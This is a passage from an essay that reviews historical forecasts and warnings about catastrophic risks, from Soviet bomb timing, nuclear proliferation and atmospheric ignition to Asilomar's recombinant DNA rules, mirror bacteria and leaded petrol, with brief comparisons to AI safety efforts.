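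They also thought the race was likely to end in a war. They assumed the attacker would have an overwhelming advantage, because he could hide bombs in American cities beforehand and the survivors would have only aircraft to strike back with. They did not foresee missiles in submarines, which made retaliation close to certain because an attacker cannot easily find and destroy the submarines.

### When would the Soviets have a bomb?

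The first Soviet test surprised almost everyone in Washington, although the government had spent four years trying to predict it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was among those whose predictions were least accurate. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, found that Groves's statements from the autumn of 1945 gave three different ranges for how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb, each longer than the last.

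| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | As early as 1947–48 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 1948–49 | Right |
| Szilárd | October 1945 | About 1951 | 2 years too late |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65, probably the later date | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | 2 years too late |
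| Arthur Compton, head of the Chicago laboratory | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | At least 3 years too late |
| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 possible | 4 years too late |

Groves was an engineer, and he thought the hard part was industry rather than physics. The companies that had built his plants agreed. One executive estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one that separated uranium by forcing it as a gas through millions of fine barriers, according to War on the Rocks. In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if America had sent them the complete blueprints in 1945. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which comes from reactors, so the Soviets did not need that plant to build it. And their spies had in fact sent them much of the design. (Ord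 draws a lesson for AI from how badly the secret kept.)

Groves had also bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, which few other forecasters knew. Gordin notes that people with more access to classified information tended to expect a longer wait, and were further from the truth. The physicists did not necessarily understand the problem better, because uranium shortages and a ruined economy did slow the Soviets more than anything else, as Groves had said they would. But he did not account for Stalin, who could force a starving country to build a nuclear industry.

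The CIA made a similar mistake with better evidence. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how, in early 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, revealed that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons a month. The analysts worked this out but decided that the Soviets could not be running so large a programme, because pre-war geological surveys showed too little uranium in the country. The CIA last repeated its estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested one.

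Many forecasters who said "five years" meant different things. Few specified whether a country was five years from understanding the physics, a working reactor, a test or a useful stockpile. Gordin also found that the five years tended to start again each time someone repeated the figure. The agreement between forecasters was therefore weaker evidence than it looked.

### How many countries?

After the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, the worry shifted to how many more countries would follow. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that "10, 15, or 20 nations" would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). China became the fifth nuclear power when it tested a bomb in October 1964.

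Kennedy was more careful as president. In *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), he said he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and he saw a possibility of 25 sometime in the 1970s. He was a politician rather than a practitioner, though he had the government's experts to advise him.

| Year | Kennedy's forecast | Countries with nuclear weapons or a tested device |
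|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel, which has never admitted it |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7, after India's test of 1974 |
| 2026 | None | 9 |

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine nuclear-armed countries together have about 12,187 warheads in 2026. South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them, is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it made itself.

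Kennedy's 1960 forecast was too high, unless "nuclear capacity" meant only the ability to build a bomb, in which case it is too vague to score. His defenders usually argue that his warning worked, because governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors check. But the treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years after the forecast's end date, so it cannot explain why the forecast was wrong.

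The defence is more plausible for 1963, since Kennedy's forecast that March was conditional on failing to get a test ban. The ban he got in August still allowed underground tests, so it did not stop a determined country from developing a bomb. The later non-proliferation treaty, together with American pressure and promises of protection, did more to limit the spread. Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan and South Korea all did some work towards a weapon before 1975 and later gave up. If all four had finished in time, the total for 1975 would have been 11, still well short of 15. Other countries might have started without the treaty, but nobody knows how many. The 1963 forecast was therefore probably partly self-defeating and also too high.

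The treaty had causes besides the warning. Hatz reports an argument that it became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and so had a common interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea signed but later left. The number of countries with nuclear weapons could still grow. DW (2026) reports that more governments are again relying on nuclear weapons for their defence, and names Sweden as one whose policy has changed drastically.

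### Forecasts over 25 years

Kennedy gave no probabilities, so his record does not show how well experts can judge which countries will build a bomb. The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected do. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in proliferation, and 34 in 1997, eleven of them specialists. Each gave the chance that 21 candidates, mostly countries, would become declared nuclear powers, at a rate of about one candidate a minute. The researchers scored every answer with the same rule:

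score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the country went nuclear and 0 if it did not, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over 25 years the specialists averaged 0.05 and the other forecasters 0.08. Saying that no country would ever go nuclear would have scored 0.12. The specialists gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the others.

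If one picks a country that went nuclear and one that did not, the specialists' forecasts rank the two correctly about 97% of the time and the generalists' 89%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the follow-up article that reports these figures, suggests that the questions may have been fairly easy and the forecasters unusually good. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

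Even so, the forecasters as a group expected too much proliferation. About 12% of the candidates went nuclear within 25 years, while the average forecast was about 18%. The forecasters knew about the treaty when they answered, so people who worry about proliferation seem to overestimate it somewhat even when they allow for efforts to prevent it.

### Snow's certainty

In December 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a physicist and recruited scientists for the government, warned a meeting of American scientists that if the arms race continued, China and several other states would have nuclear bombs within six years. Within ten years at most, he said, some of the bombs would go off through accident, folly or madness. He called this a certainty and said that an agreement to disarm carried only a risk.

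China had the bomb within four years of Snow's forecast, but between the forecast and 1970 nuclear weapons exploded only in tests. Snow was wrong on his own terms, because he gave a deadline and claimed to be certain. The same outcome would have counted only slightly against someone who had put the chance at 30%. It is still unclear whether the danger was small all along or the world was lucky.

The argument for calling Snow's warning a false alarm is that the safeguards worked. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. In both crashes the ordinary explosives inside some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion, because the designers had planned for such accidents. Governments also became more careful after Snow spoke. The Americans began fitting electronic locks to their weapons, and in 1963 Washington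 and Moscow set up a direct line. Snow's warning may have prompted some of this caution and so made what he predicted less likely, though it is hard to show that he had much influence.

The first evidence for luck came four weeks after his speech, when a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy forced a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo to the surface. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) writes that the submarine came close to firing the torpedo. Kennedy said after the crisis that he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. His adviser McGeorge Bundy, 26 years later, put it at up to one in a hundred. Neither man knew about the torpedo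 when he made his estimate, and Scouras thinks one could still argue for either figure.

Near misses are hard to interpret because in each one something failed and something else prevented disaster. People interpret them according to what they already believe. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters who considered nuclear deterrence fragile also counted more close calls in the Cold War and expected more danger over the next century. Those who considered it robust have scored better so far, but only because there has been no nuclear war.

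The quiet years do rule some things out. If the chance of nuclear use is the same every year,

chance of n quiet years = (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

| Yearly risk | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 81 quiet years (1945–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 92% |
| 1% | 90% | 44% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 11% | Practically zero |

To be even 90% sure of an explosion within ten years, Snow would have needed to think the risk was about 20% a year. A risk that high since 1945 is not credible, but 81 years without nuclear use would be unsurprising whether the annual risk was 1% or 0.1%. Over a century, the first gives a 63% chance of nuclear use and the second about 10%. The risk also varies over time, and a few days in 1962 may account for much of the total.

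Published estimates cover most of this range and extend beyond it. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their answers ran from 0 to 100%. Scouras also lists forecasts of nuclear terrorism from the same decade. The physicist Richard Garwin put the risk to an American or European city at 20% a year, two former officials said 50% within a decade (about 7% a year), and another expert said less than 1% within a decade. No such attack has happened. If Garwin's figure were right, the chance of having no attack from 2007 to 2026 would have been between 1% and 2%, so his estimate was almost certainly too high, unless counter-terrorism cut the risk enormously. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the chance of a crisis like the one over Cuba that ends in nuclear use at 0.1% to 0.2% a year, and events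 since then are consistent with that.

Snow's deadline passed, so his forecast as he stated it was a false alarm, but the broader warning that bombs will someday go off is unresolved. More recent forecasters have been less certain than he was. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5%, or about 0.2% a year. A group of forecasters with strong contest records said 1%.

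## Runaway accidents: the burning atmosphere and escaped recombinant organisms

C. P. Snow expected an accident to set off a nuclear bomb. Years earlier, before the first bomb was built, some physicists had wondered whether a single explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. In the 1970s biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. The physicists relied on calculation because nobody would survive a burning atmosphere to learn from it. A microbe that had spread around the world could not be recalled either, but the biologists had too little theory to calculate the risk, so they paused, wrote safety rules and later used mice to test one of their fears.

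### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might heat the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The fusion would heat more air, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Hans Bethe estimated that such a chain reaction was very unlikely, but Oppenheimer still went to Arthur Compton's holiday home in Michigan to discuss it with him. Compton was an expert on how very hot air cools. He recalled that they wanted experiments to confirm that the air would not burn. But when the Americans tested the first bomb in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. James Conant, who was watching, had expected a short flash, and the light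 lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### The calculation in LA-602

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument for safety in August 1946, a year after the test, in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier version in 1943. The three asked whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger.

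The three physicists began with the energy that fusion in the air would release. Most of the air is nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei break up more easily than oxygen nuclei. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse to form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, which releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), about a tenth of the energy from splitting a uranium nucleus. They assumed that every fusion would release this much. Nuclei rarely get close enough to fuse because they repel each other electrically, but in their most pessimistic calculation the physicists ignored this repulsion and assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react.

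Then they worked out the losses. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons. As the electrons swerve past nuclei they give off X-rays, and air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. They compared the two rates:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy released per second

The reaction dies out if the factor is above 1. The factor falls as the air gets hotter, which Teller and his colleagues called disquieting. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes their lowest figure, about 1.6 at just above 10 MeV. That temperature is more than 100 billion degrees, while nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million.

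A factor of 1.6 would be a thin margin if a bomb could create those conditions, but no bomb ever tested has come close. The hot region would also have to be about 57 metres in radius, or the fast particles from each fusion would escape before heating it. To heat that much air to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split about 1,500 tonnes of uranium completely, whereas the Hiroshima bomb split about one kilogram. The most powerful bomb ever tested, a Soviet one of 50 megatons in 1961, released about a five-hundredth of the energy needed. A large hot region would also cool faster than a small one, because X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off more energy.

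Teller and his colleagues admitted that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had assumed, as the physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. They wanted more work on the question because their argument was complex and no satisfactory experiments supported it.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator and used it to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists on the project, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, showed that neither the air nor the sea could burn. The sea would ignite only if it contained twenty times as much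 deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb were 400,000 times as powerful as the Soviet one.

As a warning, Teller's idea was a false alarm, because the air would not have burned whatever anyone did. But he raised it as a question, and physicists close to him answered it correctly before the first test, using a theory that he and George Gamow had developed in the 1930s to explain how stars burn.

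### Three in a million

People still disagree about how sure the physicists were in 1945. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth were more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been such a probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's number. LA-602 compares energies and does not give a probability.

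AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* partly supports Buck's account, because Compton lived for three years after her article and never disputed it. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Compton told Buck that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. His limit was therefore strict by his own standards, though he and a few colleagues set it in secret on everyone else's behalf.

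The public heard about the risk soon after the war, although AI Impacts writes that it did not learn of it until many years later. Time reported Bethe telling a Senate committee that atomic bombs were extremely unlikely to ignite the air or the sea. Before the underwater test at Bikini Atoll in 1946, the Nobel prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman worried that the water might explode, though he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. His main fear was that the public would turn against science if it learned that the case for safety had been flimsy. Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the test, assured the public that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas and drop every ship to the bottom. He was right because, as Wiescher explains, hydrogen very rarely fuses with the oxygen in water and releases little energy when it does.

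### Castle Bravo and the wrong forecast

Eight years later, Los Alamos got a different calculation badly wrong when it forecast the power of a hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded the bomb, called Castle Bravo, at Bikini on 1 March 1954, with a force of 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the forecast as 6 to 7 megatons, and the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives it as 6, so the bomb was up to two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

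The usual explanation is that the designers wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb's fuel, was inert. A neutron splits the other kind, lithium-6, and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. A fast neutron can also split lithium-7, which produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to make more. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives this account, as do well-known histories of the bomb.

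The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) confirms that scientists knew little about the lithium-7 reaction before the test. In March 1954 a Los Alamos physicist published an estimate of how often it happens, and by July the laboratory's figure was more than six times as high. But in modern simulations at Los Alamos, where Bates and Chadwick work, lithium-7 added little to the explosion. They were surprised enough to ask Livermore for an independent check, which gave a similar result. They suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, but think nobody may ever fully explain the error.

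The designers' best estimate of the yield was poor, but eleven days before the test they had sent the scientists in charge a maximum possible yield about as large as the actual one (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013, *Castle Bravo*). One of those scientists, William Ogle, had already positioned aircraft in case the bomb was even bigger, which may have saved their crews. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the islands even if the forecast had been right, so the error made the contamination worse but did not cause it.

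Bravo is a good reason to distrust a forecast with little room for error. If LA-602 had underestimated the energy from fusion by a factor of two and a half, its worst-case safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to about 0.6, and the air could in theory have burned at a temperature of 10 MeV. Its conclusion would still have been correct, because no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature.

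### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues use Bravo to make a general point about very small risks. A safety study gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound, but someone deciding whether to go ahead needs the overall chance:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a study puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the study has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Similarly, Bethe's "simply impossible" means the risk is zero if his reasoning is sound, but it doesn't reduce the risk that comes from a possible flaw in that reasoning.

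An error rate of one in a thousand is not high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and studies in which hospital staff got 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Their own paper also seems to contain an error, in its account of lithium-7.

The weakness of their method is that nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that the same formula would rule out dropping a pencil. Nobody has suggested a way for a pencil to destroy the world, they answer, so not dropping it seems just as risky. For real cases they recommend looking for several independent arguments, since all of them would have to fail together. By the 1960s there were several reasons to think the air would not burn, including the LA-602 calculation, the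 Oak Ridge measurements and a large number of nuclear explosions.

Past nuclear explosions are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because if one had burned the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to count it. The same problem affected a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island. In 1999, physicists answered fears that the collider might destroy the earth, partly by arguing that natural collisions in space had never had such an effect. Five years after it started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

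### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Biologists in the 1970s could not do a calculation like the one in LA-602. They had just learned to copy pieces of DNA inside bacteria. Certain enzymes cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, and many leave loose ends that stick to any DNA cut by the same enzyme. A second enzyme seals the join. Biologists usually put the chosen piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can take up and copy, so one altered bacterium can multiply into billions overnight.

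Paul Berg gave up an experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Bob Pollack and others had feared that the experiment's altered *E. coli* might escape, settle in people's intestines and expose them to the virus's genes.

Berg's method was laborious, and few laboratories could have copied it. At a conference in 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that would soon let almost any laboratory combine DNA from any two organisms. Grace recounts that the audience was excited, then alarmed, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The academy set up the committee under Berg that published the letter of July 1974.

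The letter asked biologists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. It also urged them to think carefully before using ordinary animal DNA, which might contain hidden viruses. The pause was voluntary, but Grace found that everyone seems to have followed it.

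### The rules from Asilomar

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They had no record of past accidents with recombinant organisms to generalise from. Grace describes the arguments they used instead. The microbiologist Bernard Davis reasoned from natural selection that altered bacteria would compete badly with wild ones and die out. Others imagined what would happen if gut bacteria changed worldwide, or looked for mechanisms that might make a harmless microbe dangerous. The questions required knowledge of how epidemics spread, which most participants probably lacked.

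Until the very end, the organisers did not expect agreement, but most participants accepted their plan. Research would resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, would stay off limits. The Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg voted against the plan, as did Stanley Cohen. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, turned the plan into detailed rules in June 1976.

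| Level | Precautions | Example of DNA put into *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice | From bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* |
| P2 | Restricted entry, steam sterilisation of waste | From most cold-blooded animals |
| P3 | Air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, protective cabinets | From mammals other than primates |
| P4 | Airlocks, sealed cabinets, showers on leaving | From tumour viruses |

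The rules also required weakened bacteria for the riskier experiments, so that any that escaped would die. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain that needed chemicals missing from the gut and was killed by bile salts. The NIH required that no more than one cell in 100 million survive outside the laboratory. Even at that rate, a spill of a billion bacteria would leave about ten survivors, so laboratories needed both kinds of barrier. Curtiss's strain later proved hardier than people had believed.

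### The mouse experiments

Two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. They used polyoma, which causes tumours in rodents but does not infect people. Mice catch it very easily and then make antibodies against it, so even a slight infection would show up in their blood. The rules applied to the test too, so the team had to work in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, a former centre of biological weapons research.

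Rowe and Martin's team put the complete DNA of the virus into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the live bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and tested the mice for antibodies. None of these mice became infected. The team also injected mice with purified DNA to check whether the viral genes still worked. This DNA caused infections once the researchers had cut the viral part out of the plasmid.

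When the results appeared in 1979, many biologists took them as proof that the technique was safe. Critics pointed out that some of the injected material carried two copies of the viral DNA end to end, and that this could infect mice without being cut first, because a mouse's own cells can free a complete copy from the pair. Recombinant DNA could therefore carry a virus into an animal by a new route, though far less effectively than the virus itself. The experiment also tested only one virus in one type of bacterium. It was good evidence against Berg's original worry, but it provided little evidence about the risks from toxins or drug resistance.

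In 1975 British researchers had also found that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, disappeared within days from the guts of volunteers who were given it. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that nobody was likely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident. The NIH relaxed its rules in January 1979 and again in 1980, and within a few years it exempted most experiments.

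The warning about the experiments that worried biologists in 1974 was a false alarm. Since 1980, laboratories all over the world have done a vast number of such experiments, and none is known to have caused an epidemic. Asilomar's supporters might argue that the warning led to precautions that prevented an accident, but laboratories took few special precautions in these later experiments.

### Was the caution a mistake?

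Berg came to agree that the danger was small. AI Impacts quotes him saying in 2007 that the group had "overestimated the risks", but that it had no data and "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". In 2015 he said that the committee's members had privately believed the experiments carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero.

If that is an accurate memory, their forecast was better than it looks. Grace argues that someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can still sensibly prepare for it, and that scientists should not be marked down for urging caution. People who thought the risk was even smaller were better forecasters, but it is unclear whether they had better reasons. Nobody at Asilomar knew how often DNA moves between species in nature, and this movement makes artificial combinations less strange than they seemed. Scientists still disagree about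 whether the organisers should have known better, and Grace found no strong argument for safety that the organisers had clearly missed.

Watson had signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind, and Cohen and Boyer also criticised the process. The pause did little harm, since it lasted only about seven months, but the rules that followed did more. American biologists could hardly work on the DNA of tumour viruses until 1979, which slowed research into cancer. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to Porton Down, the British military research centre, because it needed a P4 laboratory to copy the human insulin gene. After weeks of work in protective suits, the team had instead copied the gene for rat insulin, which had contaminated its sample. Genentech, a new company in California, avoided these restrictions by building its insulin genes chemically, and made human insulin first.

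The conference also had benefits that did not depend on whether the original danger was real. Grace reports that many researchers had moved into molecular biology from other fields with no training in handling microbes, and that their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. Asilomar made them learn basic laboratory safety. Berg believed it also won scientists a lot of public trust. The scientists also had the less noble aim of avoiding regulation by Congress, and they succeeded.

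The precautions might not have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. These would prevent half the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month. The scientists had also left themselves few options if the risk turned out to be worse than they thought. Their rules allowed for banning particular experiments, but many of them felt that nobody should restrict science, and they probably would not have closed down the whole field because of a moderate risk that nobody could prove.

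### What the conference left out

The Asilomar organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. One working group still added a statement calling for a treaty against military uses, although the Biological Weapons Convention already existed. The Soviet Union had signed it in 1972, but within two years it secretly began a huge new weapons programme, partly to exploit the new genetics. Its scientists later developed antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. People at Asilomar had feared this kind of accident, but this one involved natural bacteria and an army laboratory.

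David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that natural organisms still make better weapons than artificial ones. He thinks worrying about engineered weapons probably distracted people from the natural kind. Even if he is right, leaving weapons out meant the rules covered the people least likely to do harm on purpose.

The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that the conference participants considered only experiments they wanted to do, and ignored companies and other users. Genentech opened the following year. Companies voluntarily followed the NIH rules, and commercial use has caused no epidemic. The most serious suspected accident happened in 1989, when a food supplement called L-tryptophan made more than 1,500 Americans ill and killed at least 37. The Japanese manufacturer had begun using a new strain of engineered bacteria, but it had also cut back on filtering. Investigators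 blamed impurities and could not establish whether the engineering had contributed to them.

The 1976 rules banned the deliberate release of altered organisms, but American regulators allowed the first field trials of engineered bacteria in 1987, and farmers have grown engineered crops on a large scale since 1996. Some engineered plants have escaped. In 2003 a lawn grass engineered to resist a common weedkiller spread from trial fields in Oregon. It still grows along irrigation ditches there, and farmers regard it as a nuisance. The grass escaped, survived and spread, as people in 1975 feared an altered organism would, but it caused a weed problem rather than a disaster.

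### Mousepox and mirror bacteria

The reassuring results of the 1970s depended on weak laboratory bacteria. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that adding a gene to a virus that already causes disease had made it deadlier. They wanted to control plagues of mice with a virus that would make the animals infertile, so they added a gene for an immune-system protein to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, and even some that had recently been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. Davis had argued that recombinant organisms would be at a disadvantage in nature. He may have been right about how well they spread, but an organism that spreads poorly can still be much deadlier than its parent.

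Ten years later two teams altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers paused such work for a year in 2012, and the American government stopped funding some of it from 2014 to 2017. Disagreement about the origin of Covid-19 has made the debate over this research much fiercer. By 2023 nearly all the American intelligence agencies that studied the virus had concluded that nobody had engineered it, but they disagreed about whether it reached people from an animal or through a laboratory accident. The specific fears of 1974 were mistaken, but the general warning that research might start an epidemic remains unresolved at best.

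Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would have all of them reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create such a cell, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to notice one, because they recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and other natural enemies might fail to attack it too, so it could infect people, animals and plants and spread without limit. The scientists thought that building one would take at least ten years and asked colleagues not to try.

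One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness. The scientists replied that it could live on nutrients that are identical to their mirror images. Nobody can test this safely with a living mirror cell. Natural gene exchange and laboratory experience made ordinary recombinant DNA less frightening, but natural organisms do not exchange genes with mirror ones, and biologists have no experience of handling mirror organisms.

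In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the conference. Their programme included biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms, artificial cells and the use of AI in biology, so it covered much of what the organisers had excluded in 1975. Most of those present agreed that nobody should build mirror bacteria, but they did not produce a single set of rules. Such rules would have been harder to enforce than in 1975, when a few public bodies paid for most of the research, because companies and private laboratories in many countries can now do it.

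### How closely Asilomar resembles work on AI

Grace compared the 1975 conference with AI safety work on the six features that make such work look unlikely to succeed.

| Feature | Asilomar | AI safety, as Grace saw it in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger new? | Partly. New organisms, but familiar kinds of disease | Yes, more so |
| Do eminent scientists doubt it? | Some did, but others led the effort | AI researchers rarely led it |
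| Is the danger hard to predict? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the remedies useless if the danger is not real? | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Some are, but basic research is useful anyway |
| Is there little feedback on whether they work? | Yes | Yes |
| Did work start at least fifteen years ahead? | No | Yes |

The comparison is weakest on timing, because the biologists were worried about experiments they could already do. Berg remembered discussing only benefits when talking about the distant future. People at Asilomar also correctly expected the rules to loosen as evidence came in. People working on AI safety usually expect the danger to grow as systems improve, so starting with strict rules and relaxing them later suits them less well.

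The second row is now dated. By 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a winner of his field's highest award, was among those calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, but AI Impacts noted at the end of that year that no pause had followed. Biologists in 1974 found it easier to stop because there were few of them, they had the same funders, and the experiments they gave up were worth much less than a leading AI model is now.

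Mirror bacteria are a closer match to AI than recombinant DNA is. The scientists who warned about them are eminent, as Berg's committee was, but they gave their warning at least ten years before anyone could build the bacteria. Their remedy, not making the bacteria, is also simpler than anything available for AI. Laboratories would lose very little by it, because mirror molecules made without living cells could serve most of the same purposes.

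## Slow harm from everyday use: leaded petrol and radioactive fallout

Lead from car exhausts and radioactive dust from bomb tests reached almost everyone on earth, but in doses so small that hardly anyone could tell whether they had been harmed. Scientists based their warnings about both on what larger doses did to people.

### Why a short test can miss a slow poison

A test on a small group can easily miss a rare illness, just as many years can pass without a nuclear war even if there is a small risk of one each year. Suppose a fuel additive makes one in 500 exposed people ill within two years. The main American test of leaded petrol covered 134 exposed men, so it would have had a 76% chance of finding no victims. At that rate, the same exposure across the whole US population in the 1920s would have made about 230,000 people ill.

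Many slow poisons make a lot of people slightly worse off rather than a few obviously ill. IQ scores average 100, with a standard deviation of 15, so a child who has lost 2.6 points looks like any other child. To have a good chance of detecting that loss, a researcher would need to compare about 500 exposed children with 500 unexposed children who were otherwise alike. But if every child lost 2.6 points, the share scoring below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, would rise from 2.3% to 3.4%. Holtcamp (2012) makes the same point in *Brain Tax* about studies that call an effect "clinically insignificant". The phrase describes the effect on one child, but a mild effect can still be a large burden across a population.

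Time makes detection harder still. Lead builds up in bones over years, and most cancers caused by radiation appear decades later.

### Lead in the engine

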